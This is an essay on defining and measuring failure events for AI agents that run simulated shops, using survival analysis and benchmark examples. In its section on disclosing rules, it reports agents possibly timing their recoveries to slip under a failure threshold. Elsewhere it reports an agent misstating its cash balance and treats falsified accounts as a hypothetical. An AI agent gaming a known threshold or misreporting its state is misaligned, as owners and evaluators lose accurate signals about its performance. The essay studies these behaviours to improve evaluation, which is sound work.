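A hypothetical shop starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. While the agent works, the shop makes $8 a day after the fee. The agent breaks down permanently at a constant hazard rate of 0.01 per day, after which the shop sells nothing and loses $2 a day. The shop goes bankrupt after ten consecutive days of unpaid fees.

If the agent breaks down on day T, the shop has 500 + 8T dollars, which pays the fee for another 250 + 4T days. Adding the ten-day grace period gives the day of bankruptcy:

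T + (250 + 4T) + 10 = 5T + 260.

Each day of work therefore postpones bankruptcy by five days, because the day itself passes and its earnings pay the fees for four more. The agent goes bankrupt within a year only if it breaks down by day 21, since 5 × 21 + 260 = 365. The chance of that is 1 − exp(−0.21), or 19%, while the chance of breaking down at any time in the year is 1 − exp(−3.65), or 97%.

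| Day | Agents that have broken down | Agents that have gone bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 0% |
| 260 | 93% | 0% |
| 365 | 97% | 19% |
| 607 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 77% |

In this model, the median agent breaks down on day 69 and goes bankrupt on day 607. Every breakdown leads to bankruptcy, so the two definitions eventually give the same failure rate, but most studies would stop long before then.

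The definition also changes how the hazard appears to vary with age. The hazard of breakdown is the same every day, but the hazard of bankruptcy is zero for 260 days and 0.002 a day afterwards, only because an agent that has broken down takes time to use up its money. From day 260 onwards, the survival curve for bankruptcy is exp(−0.002(t − 260)). A researcher who recorded only bankruptcies might wrongly conclude that agents become unreliable after eight or nine months, perhaps because their notes grow too long.

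Changing the shop's finances changes the bankruptcy rate without making the agent any better or worse.

| Change to the shop | Broken down by day 365 | Bankrupt by day 365 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 19% |
| No grace period | 97% | 21% |
| Starting cash of $100 | 97% | 46% |
| Starting cash of $1,000 | 97% | 0% |
| Owner withdraws each day's profit | 97% | 65% |

The grace period hardly matters, because a broken agent never brings the balance back above zero. The owner's withdrawals matter much more. If the owner takes out the $8 profit every day, the balance stays at $500 while the agent works, and bankruptcy comes at T + 260. Two owners with identical agents could report bankruptcy rates of 19% and 65%, depending only on whether they left the profits in the account.

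How much an agent seems to have improved also depends on which event counts as failure. If a new model halves the hazard of breakdown to 0.005 a day, the share of agents that break down within a year falls from 97% to 84%, while the share that go bankrupt falls from 19% to 10%. You could accurately say that the new model cuts failures by almost half if failure means bankruptcy, or that more than four in five agents still fail if it means breakdown.

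Studies of rarer events also need more runs. The relative error of an estimated rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of events. With 100 runs, a researcher could expect 97 breakdowns and 19 bankruptcies, which give errors of about 10% and 23%. Measuring the bankruptcy rate as precisely as the breakdown rate would take about five times as many runs.

The model's weakest assumption is that no agent ever recovers. Suppose a broken agent has a 1% chance of recovering each day. Even if it broke down on the first day, it would have 260 days to recover, and the chance of it still being broken after that is only 0.99²⁶⁰, or 7%. Most breakdowns would then never lead to bankruptcy, and the two failure rates would stay far apart however long the study lasted.

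### Bankruptcy rates in CEO-Bench

The hazard is rarely known for real results, but published survival times allow a rough estimate. Chen and colleagues list the average number of days each model's company survived. Multiplying each average by three, the number of runs per model, and adding the results gives about 16,400 run-days (one run-day is one day of operation in one run). There were 25 bankruptcies, or one per 656 run-days.

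The pooled rate of one bankruptcy per 656 run-days combines models that differ greatly, so its close match to the share of runs that survived is misleading. At a constant hazard of 1/656 a day, 47% of runs should last the full 500 days, and 48% did (23 of 48). But the four models that went bankrupt in every run (GLM 5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20) had 12 bankruptcies in about 1,400 run-days, or one per 116, while the other twelve models had 13 in about 15,000, or one per 1,154. Selecting the four because they always failed exaggerates the difference, though probably not by enough to explain a factor of ten.

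Pooling also distorts how the hazard appears to change over time. The average, standard deviation and longest survival time are enough to work out when each of three runs ended, apart from small rounding errors, and then to count the bankruptcies in each 100-day period.

| Days | Bankruptcies, all 16 models | Per 1,000 run-days | Bankruptcies, without the four models that always failed | Per 1,000 run-days |
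|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 101–200 | 11 | 2.9 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 201–300 | 5 | 1.7 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 301–400 | 3 | 1.1 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 401–500 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.9 |

Across all the models, the rate of bankruptcy triples after the first hundred days and then drops by 70%. The rise is probably due mostly to the starting cash, since a company usually needs time to lose $1 million, although one GLM 5.1 run appears to have gone bankrupt on its first day. The fall is largely a result of pooling the models, and could happen even if no individual agent became safer. By day 200, 11 of the 12 runs by the four weakest models had ended, so the agents running the remaining companies were better on average.

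Without those four models, no run goes bankrupt in the first hundred days. After that, the rate is about one bankruptcy per 1,000 run-days, with no clear trend. This pattern resembles the breakdown model, in which the hazard is zero at first and then constant, but 13 bankruptcies are too few to confirm it.

Repeated runs can help separate differences between models from changes with age. Zhao argues that if agents attempt the same task several times and their results agree more often than chance would predict, the tasks differ in difficulty. The same reasoning applies to models in CEO-Bench. If every run had the same 52% chance of bankruptcy, about four of the 16 models would have had the same outcome in all three runs. Seven did, which suggests that the models differ, but this could happen by luck about one time in twelve. The bankruptcy dates are stronger evidence. All three Grok 4.20 companies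 were bankrupt by day 59, before any company run by one of the other twelve models had failed.

Three runs per model are too few to rank most pairs of models. A model that never went bankrupt could still have a true bankruptcy rate of up to 63%, and a model that went bankrupt in all three runs could have a true rate as low as 37%. Even if one model went bankrupt in every run and the other in none, that would be weak evidence of a difference, ignoring when the bankruptcies happened. If two equally good models had three bankruptcies in six runs, all three would belong to the same model one time in ten.

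All these rates depend on the bankruptcy rule. If the rule counted a run as a failure whenever its balance fell below the starting amount, nearly every run would fail and the models would rank differently.

### When one ending prevents another

Suppose that 1,000 agents each run a shop for a year, and that each month 5% of those still working go bankrupt and 15% abandon the shop. Abandonment and bankruptcy are competing events here, because the owner closes an abandoned shop immediately, so it can never go bankrupt.

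The cause-specific hazard is the rate of one kind of ending among agents that have had no ending yet, here 5% a month for bankruptcy. The cumulative incidence is the share of all agents that have had that ending by a given time. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, explain how to calculate it. For each period, multiply the share of agents with no ending so far by the cause-specific hazard, then add up the results:

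F_k(t) = Σ S(u − 1) · h_k(u), for u from 1 to t.

Here h_k is the hazard of ending k, and S is the chance that an agent has had none of the endings. In the first month, 50 of the 1,000 agents go bankrupt and 150 abandon their shops. In the second month, 5% of the remaining 800, or 40, go bankrupt. By the end of the year, 23% of the original 1,000 have gone bankrupt, 70% have abandoned their shops, and 7% are still working.

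If the researcher treats abandonment as ordinary censoring, the Kaplan–Meier method puts the share of agents that go bankrupt within the year at 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, which is twice the true figure. Treating bankruptcy as censoring in the same way gives 1 − 0.85¹², or 86%, for abandonment. The two estimates add up to 132% of the agents, which is impossible.

The 46% can still be interpreted as the risk in a world where no agent ever abandoned its shop. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* notes that researchers have read such figures this way, as the risk in an ideal world where the other endings do not exist. Even then, as with rescued agents, the figure is too low if the agents that quit were worse managers than the rest.

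Satagopan and colleagues illustrate the problem with 755 patients who had Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disease that often leads to blood cancer. One patient was alive without cancer 509 months after birth, and another had died without cancer at 522 months. The standard method treats both as censored, although only the living patient could still develop cancer. A competing event can also change the risk without eliminating it. For example, breast cancer patients sometimes have their ovaries removed, which greatly reduces the chance of ovarian cancer. Similarly, an owner who adds cash to a shop reduces its chance of bankruptcy for a while.

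Cumulative incidence can make a better agent look worse. Suppose a software update reduces abandonment from 15% to 5% a month and changes nothing else.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly hazard of bankruptcy | 5% | 5% |
| Monthly hazard of abandonment | 15% | 5% |
| Bankrupt within a year | 23% | 36% |
| Abandoned within a year | 70% | 36% |
| Still working after a year | 7% | 28% |

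Bankruptcies rise by more than half because more agents keep operating long enough to go bankrupt. An owner setting money aside for losses should use the 36%, since that is the share of shops that will fail to pay their bills. A developer who wants to know whether the update made the agent worse at managing cash should compare the hazards, which are both 5%.

The same behaviour can be a stage on the way to bankruptcy in one simulation and a competing ending that prevents it in another. In the shop that loses $2 a day after its agent breaks down, the fees continue, so researchers can still observe the bankruptcy. Medical statisticians would use an illness–death model for this. *Estimating disease incidence rates and transition probabilities in elderly patients* describes one with a healthy state, a temporary state of illness and a final state such as death. In Vending-Bench, simulated time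 stops when the agent refuses to use tools, so the business can't go bankrupt.

### Combining several events into one

A study can avoid competing endings by counting whichever comes first, which statisticians call a composite event. Its hazard is the sum of the cause-specific hazards. In the shop example, that is 20% a month before the update and 10% after it. The composite's survival curve is never above the curve for any of its parts, because the first event cannot come later than any of the others. The share of failed agents falls from 93% to 72% with the update, so the composite correctly reflects the improvement.

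A composite failure rate mostly reflects its most common event, regardless of how serious that event is. Suppose that each month 8% of agents have a brief overdraft and 1% commit fraud by falsifying their accounts. A new model reduces overdrafts to 4% but doubles fraud to 2%. The composite rate falls from 9% to 6%, although most owners would much prefer the old model. A composite of abandonment and bankruptcy is easier to defend because both leave the owner without a working business. Publishing the rate of each event alongside the composite would reveal changes like the increase in fraud.

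### Small businesses under several definitions

Researchers who study human businesses have long had to choose a definition of failure. Watson and Everett (1996), in *Small Business Failure Rates*, set out to show how heavily the reported rate may depend on that choice. According to *Small Business Failure Rate (2010)*, a blog post that summarises their results, they studied 5,196 start-ups in 51 Australian shopping centres between 1961 and 1990. Over ten years, 64.2% failed if failure meant that the owner gave up the business for any reason, but only 5.3% went bankrupt.

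The definition makes a similarly large difference in national figures. *Business failure and change* (Bickerdyke, Lattimore and Madge, 2000), a study for Australia's Productivity Commission, found that less than 0.5% of businesses closed each year because of insolvency. Another 2% or so were solvent but closed because their owners could not earn enough from them. Most businesses that closed were solvent and closed for non-financial reasons, such as the owner's retirement.

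| What counts as failure | Shopping-centre start-ups, per year | All Australian businesses, per year |
|---|---|---|
| The owner gives up the business for any reason | Over 9% | About 7.5% |
| The business "failed to make a go of it" | About 4% | No figure |
| The owner leaves to prevent further losses | About 2% | No figure |
| A solvent owner closes because returns are too low | No figure | About 2% |
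| Bankruptcy or insolvency | Under 1% | Under 0.5% |

The top row includes businesses sold to new owners. Bickerdyke and colleagues report that these sales account for about a fifth of the national exits. Some of them may have made the previous owner rich. An AI agent's dismissal is similarly hard to classify as a failure if the shop continues under another manager.

Competing events affect the bankruptcy rate here too. If bankruptcy occurred at a constant rate and no business left for any other reason, a ten-year total of 5.3% would mean a rate of 0.54% a year. But most of the start-ups left in other ways, and a business that has closed cannot go bankrupt later. Allowing for those exits raises the rate among surviving businesses to about 0.85% a year. Both figures fit the reported "less than 1%", but the second is more than 50% higher than the first.

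The definition can also reverse a finding about which firms are at risk. *Defining firm exit* compares a legal definition, based on a firm's official status, with an economic one, based on how many people it employs. Firms that started larger were less likely to exit under the economic definition but more likely to exit under the legal one. The failure rate also changed much more steeply with age under the legal definition. Watson and Everett suspected that the choice of definition had produced the common finding that small businesses fail more often. The definition could similarly affect whether a study finds that AI agents with more starting cash, or those that have been running longer, are safer.

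Even among distressed firms, bankruptcy accounts for fewer than half of exits. Balcaen, Manigart and colleagues (2012) examined 6,118 Belgian firms that closed or changed hands after getting into economic trouble. They found that 41% left through a court procedure, mainly bankruptcy, 44% liquidated voluntarily, and 14% merged, split up or found a buyer. A study that counted only bankruptcies would have grouped owners who closed before going bankrupt with those whose firms were never in distress.

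### Progression and death in cancer trials

Cancer researchers often need an answer before most of the patients in a trial have died. Many therefore measure progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows beyond a set threshold or the patient dies, whichever comes first. It can never be longer than the same patient's overall survival, which is the time until death from any cause.

Despite that order, a treatment can improve one measure without improving the other. *A Comparison of Response Patterns for Progression-Free Survival and Overall Survival* (Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim, 2018) analysed ten trials of nivolumab and pembrolizumab, which help the immune system attack tumours. Three trials found a statistically significant benefit on both measures, five on overall survival only, one on progression-free survival only, and one on neither. The table shows four of the ten trials.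 A hazard ratio below 1 favours the new drug, and the difference is statistically significant if the whole 95% confidence interval is below 1.

| Trial and cancer | Median time to progression or death, new drug against control | Hazard ratio | Median time to death, new drug against control | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmate 057, lung | 2.3 against 4.2 months | 0.92 (not significant) | 12.2 against 9.4 months | 0.73 (significant) |
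| Checkmate 025, kidney | 4.6 against 4.4 months | 0.88 (not significant) | 25.0 against 19.6 months | 0.73 (significant) |
| Keynote 045, urinary tract | 2.1 against 3.3 months | 0.98 (not significant) | 10.3 against 7.4 months | 0.73 (significant) |
| Keynote 021, lung | 13.0 against 8.9 months | 0.53 (significant) | Not yet known | 0.90 (not significant) |

In CheckMate 057, the median patient on the new drug progressed about two months sooner than the median patient on chemotherapy but lived almost three months longer. Progression-free survival had to be shorter than overall survival within each group, but that didn't determine which group would do better on either measure. Similarly, an agent can break down sooner than another agent and still go bankrupt later, for instance if it earned more while it was working.

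Keynote 021 is weaker evidence that the two measures disagree, because it had only 123 patients and the 95% interval for its overall-survival hazard ratio runs from 0.42 to 1.91. The drug could have more than halved the risk of death or nearly doubled it. A larger or longer trial might have found a benefit on both measures.

The threshold for progression partly explains the results of the other trials. In these trials, a tumour had progressed if the combined diameter of the measured growths increased by at least 20% and at least 5 mm from its smallest value, or if new growths appeared. With this kind of drug, some tumours seem to grow before they shrink, which doctors call pseudoprogression. The rule then records a failure in a patient whose treatment is working. A timeout can lead to the same error when an agent later recovers, as the Gemini 2.0 Flash agent did. Most of the trials were also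 unblinded, so the doctors who judged whether a tumour had grown knew which drug the patient was taking. Deaths and missed payments leave much less room for judgment.

The time between the two events also matters. *Efficacy and Safety Assessment of the Addition of Bevacizumab to Adjuvant Therapy*, a review of cancer trials, found that patients lived for about 9 months after progression in lung cancer but 21 months in ovarian cancer. Across all the trials, the correlation between progression-free and overall survival was only 0.41. Patients often receive other treatments after progression, which can obscure the effect of bevacizumab. Similarly, an owner has time to intervene if a business lasts for months after its agent breaks down.

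The earlier event can still be useful where researchers have measured how well it predicts the later one. In advanced breast cancer, *Relationship between effects on time-to-disease progression and overall survival* concluded that a treatment that delays progression can be expected to prolong life, although its effect on survival is usually smaller. *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer (2026)*, a review of treatments for a small number of secondary tumours, found a correlation of 0.80 between the effects on the two measures in 18 trials. It estimated that a hazard ratio below 0.79 for progression or death would predict an overall survival benefit.

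The link between breakdown and bankruptcy could vary just as much between businesses. In the model of the shop that starts with $500, one more day of work before the agent breaks down delays bankruptcy by five days if the profits stay in the shop, and by one day if the owner takes them out.

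## How should a study state and test its failure event?

A study should state its failure event precisely enough for someone else to apply it to the same logs and get the same dates. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes a similar practice in military procurement. The US Department of Defense defines system failure in its requests for proposals, so contractors know the definition before they bid.

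### Six requirements

The records up to a given day should be enough to decide whether the event has happened by that day. A missed payment qualifies, but a last sale does not, because another sale could still follow. In *CEO Arena* (2026), AI-run companies compete in the same market for 500 days, and a company is bankrupt when its cash falls below zero. All 53 runs passed a replay that used no language model, so anyone with the recorded decisions should be able to recompute the bankruptcies. A definition also has to specify which records count. Fan and colleagues report 177 overdrawn mornings in E-Commerce Bench, but the total is 187 if it includes an extra record from after the end of a run.

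The failure event should fit the purpose of the role. A shop that ships nothing for a month has failed its customers, but an agent running a trading account could make no trades for a month and still be doing its job well.

The failure event should not depend on what the agent reports. In one EnterpriseArena run described by Han and colleagues, GPT-5.4 wrote that cash was healthy at $6.3 million when the company had $0.55 million left and was a month from bankruptcy. The agent had stopped checking the balance and was repeating the previous month's figure.

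A definition of failure should give the length of any grace period, what resets it, and how the study treats an agent that recovers. Without these details, researchers could date the same failure to the first bad day or to the last day of the grace period, or leave it out because the agent recovered.

Starting capital should have little effect on the measured failure rate. In the model shop, doubling the initial $500 cut the one-year bankruptcy rate to zero, whereas counting 14 days without a sale as failure would give a rate of 97% with either amount. Some effect is unavoidable because real agents with more money can buy more stock, but researchers can measure it by repeating some runs with twice the cash.

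Finally, researchers should set the definition of failure before they see the runs. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models on Australian clinical policy, raised its pass mark from 90% to 95% after results were seen, which made it easier to conclude that models fail. The paper lists this as a limitation. The change does not affect the current verdict on the leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, because the interval around its score of 92.7% runs from 87.1% to 96.0% and includes both pass marks.

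Researchers can test a draft definition on a few logs before labelling the rest. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a pilot on 20 runs that revealed 14 points where the labels did not fit the logs. For example, some runs had a correct final answer but a faulty process. The researchers revised their protocol before labelling more runs, but they kept the pilot runs in the final sample. Leaving them out would have been safer because those runs had shaped the definitions.

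### Precise events in conversation studies

In the marshmallow study by Bogdanov and colleagues, an agent claims the small reward with a fixed phrase, so software can record the failure event, and only 15 of the 84,540 runs had no valid outcome. The researchers modelled the hazard h at step t as

log(h / (1 − h)) = α_t + β·x,

where α_t is the baseline for that step, x describes the experimental conditions, and β gives their effects. Telling an agent to act as a child multiplied the odds of claiming at each step by 8.65, compared with telling it to act as an adult. Letting agents see what others did made almost no difference. A study of shops could use the same model to estimate the effect of, say, a nightly restart.

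In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) measured how long nine language models kept to a correct answer under pressure. They sent up to eight follow-ups after each question, including misleading claims, emotional appeals and rudeness. They counted the first incorrect answer as the failure event and treated conversations that stayed correct for eight rounds as censored. Across 36,951 turns, abrupt changes between one follow-up and the next sharply increased the hazard of failure.

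A study of a shop can use most of this method, including a single recorded event, an end date fixed in advance, a rule for censoring, and a model of the hazard, but it can't use the same events. A program that always replied "I wait" would get a perfect score on the marshmallow test but would be useless for running a shop. Li and colleagues also used questions with known answers, whereas a decision about prices or stock rarely has one correct answer.

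If a model gives a wrong answer in round three, the study counts it as a failure even if the model returns to the right answer in round four. This rule suits a test of resistance to pressure but would be too strict for an agent running a shop.

The starting point needs to change too. Li and colleagues kept only conversations in which the first answer was correct, because a model can't abandon a correct answer it never gave. The equivalent for a shop would be to start measuring at the first sale, which would exclude the worst agents, including the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent that never stocked its vending machine.

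### Ten mechanical rules

E-Commerce Bench is closer to a real shop. Fan and colleagues wrote ten rules for recurring problems and applied each one once per run.

| Problem | Runs flagged, of 90 | Limit of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 10 | Does not flag a run that survives the year one day short of the limit |
| Overdraft that the wallet could have covered | 10 | A withdrawal might not have saved the business |
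| Payment to a supplier whose scam raises the price | 32 | Treats one membership fee like a year of inflated prices |
| Payment to a supplier that sends too little or defective stock | 35 | Does not separate missing goods from refunds |
| Repeat order from a fraudulent supplier | 38 | Includes orders placed before there was any sign of fraud |
| Supplier's opening price accepted | 58 | The opening price may already have been close to the lowest possible |
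| Prices rise over repeat orders | 44 | Stricter than the test applied to each model's pooled runs, so it can miss a trend |
| Same catalogue search made twice | 76 | A deliberate check looks the same as forgetting |
| Late order cancelled in the first 14 days | 21 | Treats one late order like many |
| Late order cancelled in the last 14 days | 11 | Includes some orders cancelled by the final settlement |

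The failure rate could range from 11% to 84%, depending on the rule. Fan and colleagues warn that the costs of these problems differ by orders of magnitude, so most of the rules are better for diagnosing problems than for deciding when an agent has failed. Recording only a yes or no for each run also leaves out the date of failure, which a survival curve needs.

Half of the rules depend on knowing which suppliers are honest. The simulator has this information, but the owner of a real shop would not. The bankruptcy rule is easier to apply to a real shop. Its main limit is that it doesn't show which surviving runs came close to bankruptcy, but a study can easily fix this by publishing the highest number of overdrawn mornings in a row for each run.

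### Should the agent know the rule?

Telling an agent the rule can greatly change its behaviour. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed data to decide whether anything in it predicted investment returns. In 110 samples, nothing did. Without a stated standard of evidence, the agents Opus, Sol and Terra wrongly reported a finding in 34%, 20% and 41% of these samples. Adding one sentence with a 5% threshold reduced the rates to 3%, 0% and 1%.

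Disclosure reduced errors there, but it can also show an agent which behavior goes unpenalized. Epoch AI deliberately uses this effect in its test on the game *Earthborne Rangers*, telling agents that only their last two playthroughs count so that they can explore in the earlier ones. Similarly, an agent that knows about a ten-day limit on overdrafts may treat the first nine days as having no penalty. The Qwen3.5-Plus agent that sold off three stores one day before the limit may have done this, though one run is weak evidence.

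An agent that knows the failure rule may still be unable to follow it. E-Commerce Bench states the ten-day limit in the agent's permanent instructions but leaves the agent to count the overdrawn mornings itself. A bank statement would give a human manager that count, so a realistic test should provide it too.

A sensible compromise is to tell the agent what an owner would tell a manager: the bankruptcy limit, the acts that lead to dismissal, and the duty to keep the shop stocked and ship orders promptly. The agent does not need to know that researchers will count 14 days without a shipment as failure, since it could then avoid failure by shipping one parcel every 13 days.

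Researchers can test whether agents time their recoveries to avoid the failure threshold by disclosing the threshold in a random half of the runs. They can also look for a cluster of recoveries just before the threshold. If every overdraft has a 30% chance of ending after each morning, about 25 of 1,000 overdrafts should last exactly eight mornings and 17 exactly nine. If 80 last exactly nine, agents are probably timing their recoveries.

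### Deciding unclear cases

Some events need a judge, for example to decide whether a message announces that the shop has closed. Judges can agree often without being reliable, because most runs may be easy cases. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each judge marked a random 5% of runs as failures, they would agree on 90.5% of runs, but κ would be zero. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which tests agents that operate ordinary software, annotators agreed on 97.7% of one agent's runs and 98.6% of another's when judging whether the agent had fully completed its tasks. Yet κ was slightly lower for the second agent, at 0.86 against 0.88, because the agreement expected by chance was higher.

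Agreeing on when a failure began is harder. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced annotators examined failures by teams of agents. Their agreement, on a related scale called Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step was decisive. *ReCast* (2026) used three language models to find the step that caused each of 1,496 failures. The three models' answers matched in 51% of cases, and 26% needed manual review. Where possible, a study should therefore have judges decide only whether an event happened and take the date from the records.

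In the marshmallow study, Bogdanov and colleagues used a language model to sort the agents' reasons for claiming the reward into seven categories, and two of the authors checked 200 of its labels. The κ of 0.83 measures how well they agreed with the model, not with each other. It applies only to the reasons, since deciding whether an agent had claimed the reward needed no judge.

Judges' agreement looks higher when it is measured after discussion. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two annotators agreed on 71.4% of 21 cases from one dataset before discussing the categories, and on 88.2% of labels of the same kind afterward. The final labels in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* were unanimous only because the annotators kept talking until they agreed. Discussing the categories is a sensible way to train judges, but a study should report how often they agreed before discussing the cases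 it counts.

*Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) recommends that studies using a language model as a judge report the model's name, its prompt, the examples used to calibrate it, and its agreement with human checks. Trying a different judge is also useful. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that three judge models ranked the systems under test in much the same order. But judges that share a bias could agree on the ranking and all overestimate the failure rate.

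Judges should not know which model ran the shop or how the run ended. A judge who knows that a shop went bankrupt in May might mistake an ordinary quiet week in March for abandonment. Researchers can remove model names from the logs and show judges only the records up to the day in question.

Using a fixed series of questions to decide whether an event counts as a failure leaves less to personal judgement. *Failure scoring Procedure*, part of a US military specification, takes this approach for equipment. For instance, if someone replaced a part on schedule before it failed, the judge does not count a failure and asks no further questions. For a shop, the first questions could be whether the sales platform was down, whether the owner had approved a closure, and whether the test software had crashed.

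The question about crashes matters because they can account for many of a study's failed runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that 26 of 58 failed runs in one collection ended when a model provider's content filter stopped the agent that coordinated the team. The test software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of 25 such runs, the collection's human labelers blamed a different agent.

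### A specification for an online shop

The following specification is for an imaginary online mug shop. The owner puts in $10,000 and wants to spend no more than an hour a week on it.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Agent | The language model with its instructions, tools and notes; replacing the model ends the run |
| Clock | Calendar days from when the agent takes control to day 180; the clock advances even if the agent does nothing, and the agent does not know the end date |
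| Primary event | Stoppage, insolvency or dismissal, whichever comes first |
| Stoppage | No order shipped by day 30, or 14 days in a row without a shipment after the first one |
| Insolvency | Bank balance plus money ready to withdraw is below zero on ten mornings in a row |
| Dismissal | The owner takes over permanently because of poor performance, or the agent attempts to falsify accounts, invent a safety record or make an unauthorised payment |
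| Date of failure | The day a count reaches its limit, or the day of the takeover or attempted act |
| Recovery | Seven days in a row with shipments; researchers record it, but it does not cancel the failure |
| Secondary events | First overdraft, first material false belief, first announcement of closure, first rescue, and 14 days in a row with total assets below 80% of the money the owner has put in |
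| Agreed help | Part of normal operation, such as approving payments |
| Rescue | The run continues, and researchers log the date and cost; a second analysis counts the rescue as failure |
| Unrelated endings | Censored, for example if the computing budget runs out or the owner moves every agent to a new model |
| Outages | Platform failures, software crashes and approved closures pause the counts; a crash of more than seven days censors the run |

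Tool calls in the wrong form do not count as an outage. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats runs that reach a fixed step limit as censored, but excludes runs that end because software cannot read the agent's output, since such endings reveal something about the agent. Excluding such runs here would hide real failures. For example, the o3-mini agent wrote its tool calls as ordinary sentences. Under this specification, the clock would keep running and the agent would fail by stoppage.

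The limit is 14 days because the slowest normal delivery takes 12. Before the main study, researchers should test the rules on agents whose condition they already know. An idle agent should fail on day 30, however much money it has. A simple program that reorders mugs when stock is low and ships every order should almost always survive. If researchers block a healthy agent's shipping tool, the stoppage rule should record a failure on the 14th day without a shipment.

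### Applying it to one log

Here is an invented log from the mug shop.

| Day | What the records show |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent takes control with $10,000 |
| 9 | The first order ships |
| 41 | The agent's notes give a stock of 300 mugs, but the warehouse has 120 |
| 43 | The notes are still wrong, and the agent cancels a restocking order because of them |
| 58–61 | The bank account is overdrawn on four mornings, but the wallet holds enough to cover it |
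| 74 | The last mug ships |
| 75–86 | Nothing ships while the agent waits for new stock |
| 87 | Shipping resumes |
| 88–101 | Total assets stay below $8,000 |
| 102 | The owner adds $3,000 |
| 119–150 | Nothing ships, although the shop has stock and unfilled orders |
| 140 | The agent writes to a supplier that the shop has closed |
| 151–171 | Orders ship every day |
| 172–180 | Bank and wallet together are below zero on nine mornings in a row |
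| 180 | Observation ends |

The next table gives this run's result under each definition, along with the figures a study should publish for all its runs.

| Definition | Result for this run | Figures to publish for all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Primary event | Failed on day 132 | Survival curve with a 95% interval and the number of runs still at risk |
| Stoppage | Failed on day 132, recovered on day 157 | Cumulative incidence and share of agents that recovered |
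| Insolvency | No failure by day 180 | Cumulative incidence and longest series of overdrawn mornings |
| Dismissal | No failure by day 180 | Cumulative incidence for each reason |
| First overdraft | Day 58 | Share of runs, and how many the wallet could have covered |
| Material false belief | Day 43 | Hazard of the primary event with and without such a belief |
| Assets below the floor | Day 101 | Share of runs below floors of 60%, 80% and 100% |
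| First rescue | Day 102 | Survival curve with rescues counted as failures, and the cost of rescues |
| Announcement of closure | Day 140 | Share of runs, and agreement between judges |

The agent's lifetime ranges from 43 days to at least 180, depending on which failure event is used. Under the primary event it is 132 days, because the second stoppage began on day 119 and reached the 14-day limit on day 132. The first stoppage doesn't count because it lasted only as long as a normal delivery.

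The stoppage limit needs its own test. The agent would have failed on day 81, while it was waiting for mugs, if the limit had been seven days, and on day 146 if it had been 28. Any limit from 13 to 32 days identifies the same stoppage, so choosing 14 days over another limit in that range changes the failure date by less than three weeks. The insolvency result is much less secure, because one more overdrawn morning would have made the shop insolvent on day 181.
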